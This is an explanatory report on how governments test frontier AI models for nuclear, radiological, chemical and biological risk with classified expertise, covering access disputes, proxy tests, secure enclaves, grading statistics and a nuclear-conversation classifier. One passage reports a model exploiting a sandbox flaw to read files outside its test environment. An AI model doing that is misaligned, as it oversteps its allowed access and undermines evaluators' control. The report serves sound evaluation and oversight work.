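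On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Cabinet Office added that this followed work with leading developers and the American government. A minister's on-the-record statement is good evidence that testing was under way, but it does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, and the government did not name the other models.

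The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. When reporters asked about it, Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Some later accounts describe a short interruption. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story on 24 September and a Telegraph story on 11 October about a White House U-turn. It does not measure how long the institute lacked any particular model, and Mythos 5.1 had by then been out for almost six weeks.

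### An institute that cannot demand models

The institute had no legal power to make Anthropic share Mythos 5.1. Developers share models with it voluntarily, because they value its findings or want good relations with the British government. The White House can offer or threaten much more, as it showed in June. When the White House asks a company to wait, the company must either disappoint a foreign tester or anger its own government.

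A large budget and secret expertise are little help without access to the models. Dstl may know exactly which step in making a chemical weapon defeats most amateurs, but it needs access to a new model to find out whether the model's answers explain that step. The institute's one partial substitute is to test open-weight models, which it can do without permission from Washington. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing such models would give Britain a rough idea of what the leading closed models could do some months ago, but no early warning about the newest ones.

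For years ministers avoided giving the institute legal powers. Clark (2025) was asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to do so. The written answer, *AI Security Institute*, said only that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. After the dispute, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the MPs listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. They wanted a separate regulator to hold the new powers, including those to pause risky training and prohibit a model's release, while the institute supplied technical evidence.

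On 19 October the British government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the plan, says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the rules if, for example, a British energy company used its model. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a new model that nobody in Britain uses yet. The bill had not become law by 30 November.

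Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. A tougher law might make that worse. It also could not force a company to break an American export order, so the next such dispute might still end in negotiations between the two governments.

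### A role beyond early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't need it. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers. It could start from Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use, and help set the standards that testers must meet before they check AI systems for essential services. They also suggest research into AI verification (ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested a system) and into tools for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

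They think Britain is well placed for this because it is not one of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. But they warn against stretching the institute's technical staff too thinly, and accept that helping to build up the industry would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

The argument is convincing about how the institute could be useful during a dispute, but weaker as a case for replacing early access, at least for national security. Good software and standards help testers everywhere, but testers still need access to an unreleased model to find out what information it can provide about nerve agents. The security agencies' knowledge is most valuable when there is still time to fix a model or warn the people at risk, so the institute would lose much of the benefit of working with them if it only had access to models after release.

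Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since widened the institute's role in a similar direction. On 30 November he offered its expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. He also relied on its written advice that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute can give such advice without any power over developers, but its warnings will become less reliable if it stops seeing the newest models.

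## How is a model tested with knowledge that its developer may not see?

Once testers have access to a new model, someone has to compare its answers with secrets that the developer may not see. Testers can install the model on a classified network and question it there. They can also ask it unclassified questions that stand in for the secret ones, or run it outside the classified network and take its answers to cleared experts for grading. Governments rarely say which method they used for a particular test, but the classification rules and a few known cases show roughly how each one has to work.

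Suppose a government has classified the soft drink recipe. Imitators usually end up with a cloudy drink because they add the citrus oil while the sugar syrup is still hot. The secret in this made-up recipe is to let the syrup cool to 40°C first. The agency that guards the recipe wants to know whether a new model would help an imitator get past that step.

### Installing the model on a classified network

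The developer hands over a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and technicians load them onto computers that the government has authorised for the secrets involved. Cleared experts can then type whatever they like. One might write, "I let the syrup cool to 40 degrees before I added the oil, and it still went cloudy. What else could be wrong?" She could not send that to the developer's servers, because the question itself reveals the secret. If the model's reply is vague, she can ask for more detail.

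The agency keeps the questions, answers and scores in-house. The institute's staff can see them if they have the right clearance and a need to know. The developer learns only what the agency shares, unless some of the developer's employees are cleared for the work.

The NNSA started testing Anthropic's models in this way in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company relied on its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that June. Testing was due to run until February 2025, so the NNSA was still examining the newer model months after its launch, when the results could no longer help Anthropic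 decide whether to release it.

The government has since built more classified systems that can run a model. By August 2025 Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that it had moved to a classified network, according to NNSA (2025). In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced its first cloud system authorised across the organisation to process Secret Restricted Data, which was also set up with Amazon. Both projects are for the government's own research, so they aren't evidence of safety testing. But an agency that already has suitable machines should be able to start a test sooner.

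Developers have good reason to worry about their weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and train away its refusals. Cutting a network off from the internet makes remote theft much harder, but the developer still has to trust the government's staff and contractors.

The agency takes a risk too, particularly if it gives the model software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. On a classified network those files could be secret, so the agency would need to keep the test machine isolated from its other work.

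Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the test. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so an agency that fine-tunes a model on classified material may have to keep that version permanently.

This is the most expensive method, because it needs secure computers, cleared technicians and a new installation for each model. It can also underestimate the danger, since a model on an isolated network can't search the web or use online tools as a real user's copy could.

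### Asking proxy questions outside

A cleared expert can instead write a proxy test, an unclassified task that needs much the same skill as the secret one. For the soft drink, she might ask why a hand cream separates if the oil is added while the water is too hot. The institute or the developer can ask the model this on ordinary computers, and any cosmetics chemist can mark the answer. Only the reason for choosing hand cream stays secret, so everyone involved can see the questions, answers and scores, and the institute can publish the results.

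Someone has to review the questions as a set as well as individually. A single question about oil and heat reveals nothing sensitive, but 50 questions about oil, heat and cloudiness would point to the difficult step in the recipe. Under the compilation rule, the set could be classified even though every question is harmless. The agency could hide the pattern by adding questions on unrelated steps, but this would make the test longer and less focused.

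The main weakness of testing a model with harmless substitute questions is that it may answer them well and still be no use to someone making a weapon. Anthropic had this problem with "creative biology" questions about harmless organisms that the nonprofit SecureBio wrote for it. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 60% on the test, up from 52% for the previous version. Anthropic expected a model that did badly to be incapable of helping with the creative work behind a new weapon, but it couldn't say what score should cause alarm. It called the questions "weak proxies" and did not rely on them to rule out its higher level of risk.

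Cleared experts could check a proxy against the real task by giving a few models both the hand cream questions and the secret drink questions on a classified network. If the models that did well on one set also did well on the other, the institute could use the hand cream test on later models with more confidence. It would need to repeat the check from time to time, since a new model might improve at one task but not the other.

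Proxy tests take a lot of expert time to write but little effort to repeat, especially if a computer can mark the answers, which depends on the kind of question. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the American institute's draft guidance recommends automated benchmarks for structured tasks with answers that testers can verify, and warns that they work less well for subjective judgements. Whether a page of advice would rescue a failing project is a subjective judgement, so it is less suited to automated marking.

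### Taking the answers inside for grading

The institute can also ask the model something ordinary, such as how to make a clear citrus drink at home, and save the answer. One line might advise letting the syrup cool to 40°C before adding the oil. Someone copies the answer onto the classified network, where a cleared expert recognises that line as the secret step and marks the answer dangerous. The institute's uncleared staff have the question and the answer but not the expert's mark. The developer may also have the question and answer in its logs, but it does not know which line matters.

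This is easier to arrange than an installation because the developer keeps control of its weights. But the expert can't ask natural follow-up questions. If she sends out a request for more detail about the 40 degrees, everyone who handles it will know which line caught her attention.

If a correct answer contains Restricted Data, the institute may also have to track down and secure every copy, including any in the developer's logs. Asking the developer to delete only that answer out of 50 would reveal which one was correct. The agency could ask the developer to delete all 50, but the developer would then lose the evidence it needs to investigate the fault.

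The main resource this testing needs is the experts' time. If an expert takes 20 minutes to grade an answer and two experts grade each one, 50 answers will take about 33 hours of expert time in total. Grading the record of an AI agent that has worked on a task for a day would take far longer.

| Method | What the agency learns | What the institute learns | What the developer learns | What the public learns |
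|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a classified network | Whether the model can solve the drink problem, even after follow-up questions | Everything, for cleared staff who need to know; otherwise a summary | Only what the agency releases | Perhaps that a test took place |
| Hand cream question asked outside | The score, and how far it trusts hand cream as a guide to the drink | The question, answer and score | The same, if it runs the test or the institute shares the results | The score, if someone publishes it |
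| Answer graded inside | Whether the answer contains the secret step | The question and answer; the grade only for cleared staff who need to know | Possibly the question and answer, but not the grade | Perhaps that a test took place |

### Could encryption hide the questions?

In an ordinary test of a private model, either the tester sends questions to the developer's computers or the developer sends its weights to the tester. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google and several partners tried to avoid both in August 2026 by putting the model and the questions together in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that uses cryptography to keep its contents private. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an outside evaluator, used the enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers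 couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

OpenMined, which makes the software, had helped UK AISI and Anthropic with a smaller trial in 2024. That trial used public material and the old open model GPT-2 in place of Claude to find out what still needed fixing. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a way to find the limits of the available security.

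In a talk summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026*, OpenMined's Koen van der Veen presented this kind of testing as a way for auditors to keep even classified data from developers. In principle, the drinks expert could ask her revealing question without anyone moving the weights to a government building. But the 2026 pilot ran on Google's own cloud, used one of the company's smaller models and included no classified questions. A government would have to authorise such a system before putting secrets on it, and an intelligence agency may be slow to trust hardware in the data centre of the company it is testing. Cleared experts would still have to grade the answers.

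### Which version to test, and what to compare it with

Whichever method they choose, testers need to decide whether to use the public version of the model, which refuses some requests, or one with reduced safeguards. During training, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of its models with no safeguards. The company says outside evaluators may test a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both ways.

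Testing both versions is better. If the reduced-safeguard model explains the cooling step and the public one refuses, only the safeguards keep the public model from giving an imitator the answer, and testers should try to bypass them. If neither version can explain the step, the safeguards matter much less for this risk.

A version of a model that never refuses requests would do the most harm if it were stolen or leaked. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would recommend security controls to outside partners for their riskier tests of its Astra model. Those partners may be small organisations that, like a civilian institute without a secure building, would find it hard to protect the model.

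Testers also have to compare the model with information that is already public. If the cooling step appears on the first page of a web search, the model has added little. Testers usually measure uplift by giving two groups of people the same task and letting only one group use the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes such a trial by Anthropic, the only one the institute found among seven companies. Participants in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

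Cleared experts could grade plans like these on a classified network, without knowing which group had written them. They might notice that a polished plan would fail at a step the rubric missed. But the groups are so small that one unusually able participant can change the result, and better graders can't correct for that.

### How much does a score prove?

Suppose cleared experts ask a model 50 questions and judge 10 of the answers dangerous. The score is 20%, but another 50 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different one. A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. One standard way to calculate it is Wilson's formula, where p is the score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96:

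(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If experts judge 20% of a model's answers to 50 questions dangerous, the confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so the true rate might be anywhere from one in nine to one in three. With 200 questions and the same score, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%, but the experts would have four times as many answers to grade.

The interval is meaningful only if the 50 questions are a fair sample of a larger group. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST's February 2026 guidance separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the experts chose the 50 hardest questions they could think of, readers can learn little from the interval about what an ordinary criminal would get from the model.

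It also assumes the grades are correct. If two experts each mark 10 of the 50 answers as dangerous, but only five of those answers are the same, both report a score of 20%. They agree on 40 answers, or 80%, but two people marking 10 answers each at random would agree on 68% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

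Because of this disagreement, the score is 10% if an answer counts as dangerous only when both experts say so, but 30% if one expert is enough. An agency should therefore report how often its graders agreed, which it could normally do without revealing any of the questions. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, though, since two people who trained in the same laboratory may make the same mistakes.

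### How a finding gets back to the developer

Once the agency has a result, it has to decide how much to tell the company. The least informative option is a bare verdict, such as "this model gives worrying help with the drink". The agency can also write an unclassified list of signs that a user may intend harm. The NNSA gave Anthropic such a list for nuclear conversations, which the company could turn into a classifier. Or the agency can ask for a particular fix, such as having the model refuse questions about adding oil to syrup, but a more precise request reveals more about the secret.

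The developer doesn't have to make the changes that the government hopes for. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* calls them "voluntary product improvements".

The developer may sometimes hear nothing after a test. An agency could stay silent because it found no problem or because it found one too secret to discuss, so the developer might mistake silence for good news. Agencies could prevent this by agreeing beforehand to reply after every test, even if only with "no objection".

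The public learns little even when a company mentions a government test. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that CAISI and other government partners had spent a week testing how well the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biology experts "in a national security context", but it gave no results. The report gave far more detail about the findings of a private panel of more than a dozen experts, who found that the model was good at summarising research but was overconfident and invented citations. Anthropic may have received a full account of CAISI's findings in private.

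A vague finding is hard to act on. To repair a fault, engineers normally reproduce it, change something, run the same test again and check that they haven't broken anything else. A company that knows only that its model gives "worrying help with the drink" can't do most of this. It could block every question about homemade drinks, but that would block many harmless questions too. It could guess that the list of ingredients is the problem and train the model to withhold it, but if the problem is the instruction to cool the syrup to 40°C, the model will still give it.

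In either case, the company would have to send the model back to the agency to check whether the change had worked. A few cleared employees would help, because the agency could show them the dangerous answer. But they couldn't put that answer into a training example on the company's ordinary computers, or explain to an uncleared colleague why the model needed the change. Proxy questions are the most practical solution. If the hand cream test is a good substitute, engineers can use it as often as they like and save the secret test for a final check.

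### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Another advantage of secret questions is that nobody can scrape them from a classified network for use as training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published tests and their answers. A model that has seen a test may get a high score from memory without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind.

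Testers can also keep unclassified questions out of the training data by keeping them private or writing them after training has finished. When OpenAI tested Astra's hacking skills, it worried that the model might have learned from public benchmarks, so it built an internal test from recently disclosed security flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Scale AI kept private the 600 questions in DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it made with CAISSI. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop it was important that models had never seen the questions.

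In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform on which one organisation supplies an unpublished dataset and a task, and another submits a model (NIST, 2026). NIST tests the model in a closed environment, so the developer never gets the data and can't train on it. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them tests for weapons risk.

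According to NIST's *FAQs* for the platform, NIST protects the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that the government must safeguard even though it isn't classified. But in its road map, NIST (2026) promises to name each model and publish its scores with a measure of their uncertainty. A secret test could offer the same protection against leaks, but the public would probably never see the scores.

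The platform is still very small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST warns that performance on the platform's few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The road map's goals for the finished system include security good enough for the government's own sensitive operational data.

How well a private test resists leakage depends on where testers run it. If they run it on the developer's servers, the company receives the questions, and the testers rely on its promise not to store or train on them. This applies both to proxy questions written by a cleared expert and to questions whose answers are graded in a classified setting. Testers can avoid this problem by installing the model on a classified network or by using NIST's closed platform, which requires no clearance. The risk of leakage therefore justifies keeping test questions private, but not classifying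 them.

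## Why did nuclear testing depend on the government?

Only the government can say for certain whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are right, and American law makes it risky for anyone else to check. An AI company can hire physicists to test what its model knows about reactors or radioactive material. But the company has no official weapon design to check the answers against, and a correct set of answers would be Restricted Data. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2024. Anthropic let the NNSA test its models, and the two then built a tool that detects conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published test results for the tool but not the NNSA's findings about the models.

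### Secret whoever works it out

The definition of Restricted Data isn't limited to information the government owns, so a fact about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone works it out, even in a private company. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's output could fall under this rule even if the model put it together entirely from public sources.

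Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is a 1979 court case. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and written an article for *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. His facts were publicly available, but the government argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year and the magazine published it, so no higher court ruled on the government's argument. Zhang and Henderson think a court would probably treat a similar account assembled by a chatbot the same way, but their prediction rests on one old, non-binding decision.

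To grade its model's answers to 50 questions about warhead design, a company would first need a written answer key. If the company's physicists wrote a correct one, it would immediately be Restricted Data, and the company would need government permission to share it even among its own staff.

This would not automatically be a crime. The criminal penalties that Zhang and Henderson describe apply to people who intend to injure the United States, or who have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. A company testing for safety does not intend this, but AI companies have publicly warned that their models might one day help people build nuclear weapons, which makes it harder for them to deny having "reason to believe". The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to forbid the project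 even if they expected to win in court.

Finding weapon secrets in its own model could also create legal trouble for a developer. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might itself be Restricted Data if anyone could retrieve such secrets from it, while for a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only the answers would be. A developer that tested thoroughly might therefore discover that it could no longer legally release the model, which is a reason not to test, or to ask the government to test first. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for this. They say informal talks with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller ones that will follow.

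### What developers could test alone

OpenAI described its own attempt in the *o1 System Card* (2024). Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had reduced safeguards, and rated how much help it gave on a scale from Low to Critical. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. Four conversations were first rated High, but further experts lowered these to Low or Medium.

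OpenAI also gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other had 87 harder questions that required calculation and tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience rather than books. The released model scored 70% on the harder set. OpenAI compared this score with those of its earlier models but not with those of human experts, so it is hard to tell whether 70% is alarming.

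The company concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, and rated the risk Low. But it said it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess "certain steps in the weapons development process". A comprehensive test would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

To decide that an alarming answer is harmless, a reviewer may need to know which step the model got wrong. OpenAI had looked for specialists with government experience, and some of them may have known this. But anyone who learned the right answer in a classified job could not have explained it to the others in an unclassified exercise. The reviewers may well have been right to lower the four ratings, but OpenAI did not publish their reasons.

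By the following spring, OpenAI had stopped treating nuclear risk as one of the dangers it measures before each major release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "nuclear and radiological" as a research category, meaning a possible danger that the company is still learning how to assess. To move to the main list, a danger has to meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track it. OpenAI did not say which criteria nuclear risk failed to meet, but it is hard to see how nuclear risk could meet this one without classified help. If a model proved dangerous, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government.

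OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, states that "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context." It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction). Its higher risk levels are about biological and chemical threats, and none is specific to nuclear weapons.

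As a result, OpenAI publishes less of its judgment on nuclear risk than it used to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic's emphasis also seems to have shifted. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When Anthropic summarised its policy tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that May, it listed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not nuclear weapons. A summary can leave things out, so Anthropic may still have been testing for nuclear risk, but readers can't reliably tell from public reports whether such tests took place.

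### From secret tests to a list of warning signs

In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden expected the government's nuclear testing of AI models to use Restricted Data. The NNSA experts who questioned Claude on a top secret system from April 2024 could therefore compare its answers with real weapon designs, which OpenAI's specialists could not do. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose what the experts found, citing the sensitivity of the work.

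By August 2025 the NNSA had spent a year testing Claude models, and Anthropic said the evaluations were continuing, though it did not name the later versions. Anthropic also announced a second stage of the project. The NNSA had used what it learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that someone might be trying to develop a weapon rather than asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.

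Such a list can be useful without revealing the secret behind it. A customs service might ask airline staff to watch for passengers who buy one-way tickets in cash and carry no luggage, and the staff can do so without knowing which investigation prompted the request. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers could look for the NNSA's warning signs without learning which of Claude's answers had been correct.

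They turned the list into a classifier, which sorts nuclear conversations into harmful and harmless much as an email filter sorts spam. Testing it was awkward because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead, which Anthropic generated from example prompts supplied by the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300.

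Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted its approach and tried again. By August 2025 the classifier was monitoring some real Claude conversations as an experimental addition to Anthropic's other safeguards.

### What does zero false alarms prove?

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are enough to work out roughly how many harmless prompts there were. All the errors must have been harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If h is the harmful share of the test set, then:

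0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were harmful and 27% harmless. For example, a set of 316 prompts would fit the published percentages if 231 were harmful, 85 were harmless and the classifier missed 12. Other totals just above 300 give similar results. This assumes all the percentages come from the same 300-odd prompts, which seems likely.

Having no false alarms among 85 harmless prompts is encouraging, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n harmless prompts without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one where this chance falls to 5%:

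(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 85 harmless prompts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.5%. The table applies the same rule to larger tests.

| Harmless prompts tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms at that rate in a million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
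| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The real number could be far below 35,000, but a test of this size can't distinguish an excellent classifier from one that would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

The distinction matters because real attempts to get help with a bomb must be very rare. Suppose there are ten among a million conversations and the classifier catches nine. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in 12 would be genuine. With a rate of 3.5%, about one flag in 3,900 would be genuine.

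The test prompts were also not a fair sample of harmless conversations, although the rule treats them as one. Anthropic acknowledged that its invented prompts were clear examples, while real conversations were "more complex and surprising". When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were harmless.

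The detection rate is uncertain too. For 219 successes out of 231, Wilson's formula gives an interval from about 91% to 97%. Disguised requests might evade detection much more often than the clear examples did. Anthropic also did not say whether its final figures came from fresh prompts. If its engineers had already used those prompts to improve the classifier, the score would be too high.

Some of Anthropic's red teamers also tested the classifier by accident. They did not know it was running when they sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, which the classifier flagged. This was a more natural test than the invented set, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any.

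### Is a chatbot much help to a bomb-maker?

This effort would be wasted if a language model made little difference to anyone's chances of building a nuclear weapon, and there are good reasons to think so. The United States built the first bombs in 1945 and North Korea tested one in 2006, long before chatbots could help. A government with physicists, engineers and money can work out a design itself, and a terrorist group without fissile material can't build a nuclear weapon however good its instructions are.

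A model could still shorten a programme that would eventually succeed anyway. This is why OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk includes helping someone to "significantly accelerate" the development of a weapon, or to get access to one, while remaining undetected. A state with a few hundred engineers might use a model to solve in months a problem with enrichment equipment that would otherwise take a year. It might also want advice on hiding what it buys. The physical barriers make it very unlikely that an amateur could build an atomic bomb with a chatbot's help, but they offer less reassurance about a government that is already trying to build one.

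Another objection is that the physics is old and much of it is public. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources. He described himself as a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, "almost any intelligent person could". According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work.

Phillips did not build his bomb, so his design may have had flaws he never learned about. The government is concerned about the details that separate a plausible drawing from a working weapon. Cleared experts know those details and can tell whether a model gets them right. The history also makes language models more relevant, because Morland and Phillips both got into trouble for combining published facts, and models do this quickly for anyone who asks.

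Still, the Phillips case is a reason not to rely too heavily on secrecy. If a student could get that far half a century ago, controls on plutonium have probably done more to prevent home-made bombs than controls on information. Zhang and Henderson similarly suggest that if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may need to focus on later steps towards a weapon instead of trying to contain the information.

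It is also hard to show that the NNSA's secret knowledge made any difference. Anthropic's published accuracy figures for the classifier show only that it usually agreed with the labels on a set of invented prompts. They do not show that Claude knew anything dangerous, or that the NNSA's list was better than one that Hecla or another uncleared specialist could have written. Anthropic could test the second point without revealing secrets by building another classifier from a list by uncleared experts, running both on the same new prompts and asking the NNSA to mark the results. If the two performed equally well, the secret tests would have added little to this safeguard.

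For now, the case for the NNSA's involvement rests on the law and on common sense. Someone who has seen a working design can judge a copy better than someone who hasn't. This is a strong argument for letting the agency test a model's nuclear knowledge, but a weaker one for involving it in the classifier, which only has to detect what a user is trying to do, not whether the model's answer would work.

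### Radiological devices are a different problem

A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind, the dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives. It would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but it could contaminate part of a city, and the cleanup could be very expensive.

A dirty bomb doesn't require fissile material or a chain reaction. Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and factories use them to inspect metal. The main obstacles are getting a strong source, avoiding detection and surviving the radiation long enough to use it. Most of the knowledge these tasks require falls outside the definition of Restricted Data.

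A company can therefore test much more of this risk by itself. Most topics in OpenAI's set of 87 hard questions were about radiological threats or sabotage, including stealing medical and industrial radioactive sources and evading radiation detectors. Only two of the listed topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, were about making a nuclear weapon or the material for one. OpenAI could write correct answers to many of these questions without creating a nuclear-weapon secret.

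Radiological testing would still benefit from official help. The government knows how well its detectors work and how facilities guard their radioactive sources, and it has good reason to keep the weak points secret. OpenAI said it would need the Department of Energy to assess how facilities secure both radiological and nuclear material. But the secrets involved in radiological testing are ordinary security secrets, and it depends less on the government than nuclear testing does. A tester without access to those secrets could still find out whether a model explains which sources are dangerous or how to handle one.

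OpenAI also uses a lower bar for radiological risk. A model would count as dangerous if it meaningfully enabled someone to create a radiological threat that they could not have created otherwise. The nuclear wording focuses on enabling or speeding up the development of a weapon without detection.

Anthropic's classifier may be less useful here. The company described the NNSA's list as a way to separate discussion of nuclear weapons from harmless discussion of subjects such as medicine, and the classifier's 94.8% detection rate is for nuclear-weapons queries. Someone planning to steal a radioactive source from a hospital might ask questions that sound like ones about nuclear medicine, and the published figures don't show how often the classifier would flag them.

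### After the announcement

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the method. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

It is unclear whether any other developer has used the classifier. The announcement named none, and according to OpenAI's governance framework, the company is still researching nuclear threat models with "national security stakeholders". Copying the software may be the easiest step. Each developer would also have to measure how well the classifier works on its own users' conversations, and a new developer would need the NNSA's time to test what nuclear information its model can produce.

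Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on its classified Venado supercomputer, but it has used them for research, including studies of how the plutonium in American warheads ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*.

The state of Anthropic's own partnership in late 2026 is also uncertain. In late February President Trump ordered agencies to phase out the company's tools over six months, and in June he rescinded the memorandum that had told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risk. Neither decision necessarily ended the NNSA's work, since the phase-out was aimed at the government's use of Claude and the Energy Department kept its own legal authority. The classifier could also have kept running without further help from the NNSA. But Anthropic would still need cleared experts to question a new model, because an old list of warning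 signs can't show what that model knows.

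## What does secret expertise add to biological and chemical testing?

Secret expertise matters less in biology and chemistry than in nuclear testing, because scientists publish most of what they know. A company can hire a virologist to check a model's answers, and neither needs a clearance. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of the Restricted Data rule. Governments still hold secrets in these fields, including records of old weapons programmes and intelligence about groups that have tried to make weapons. This knowledge could help testers choose what to test, but no public case shows that it has changed a decision about a model.

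### What governments know that scientists don't

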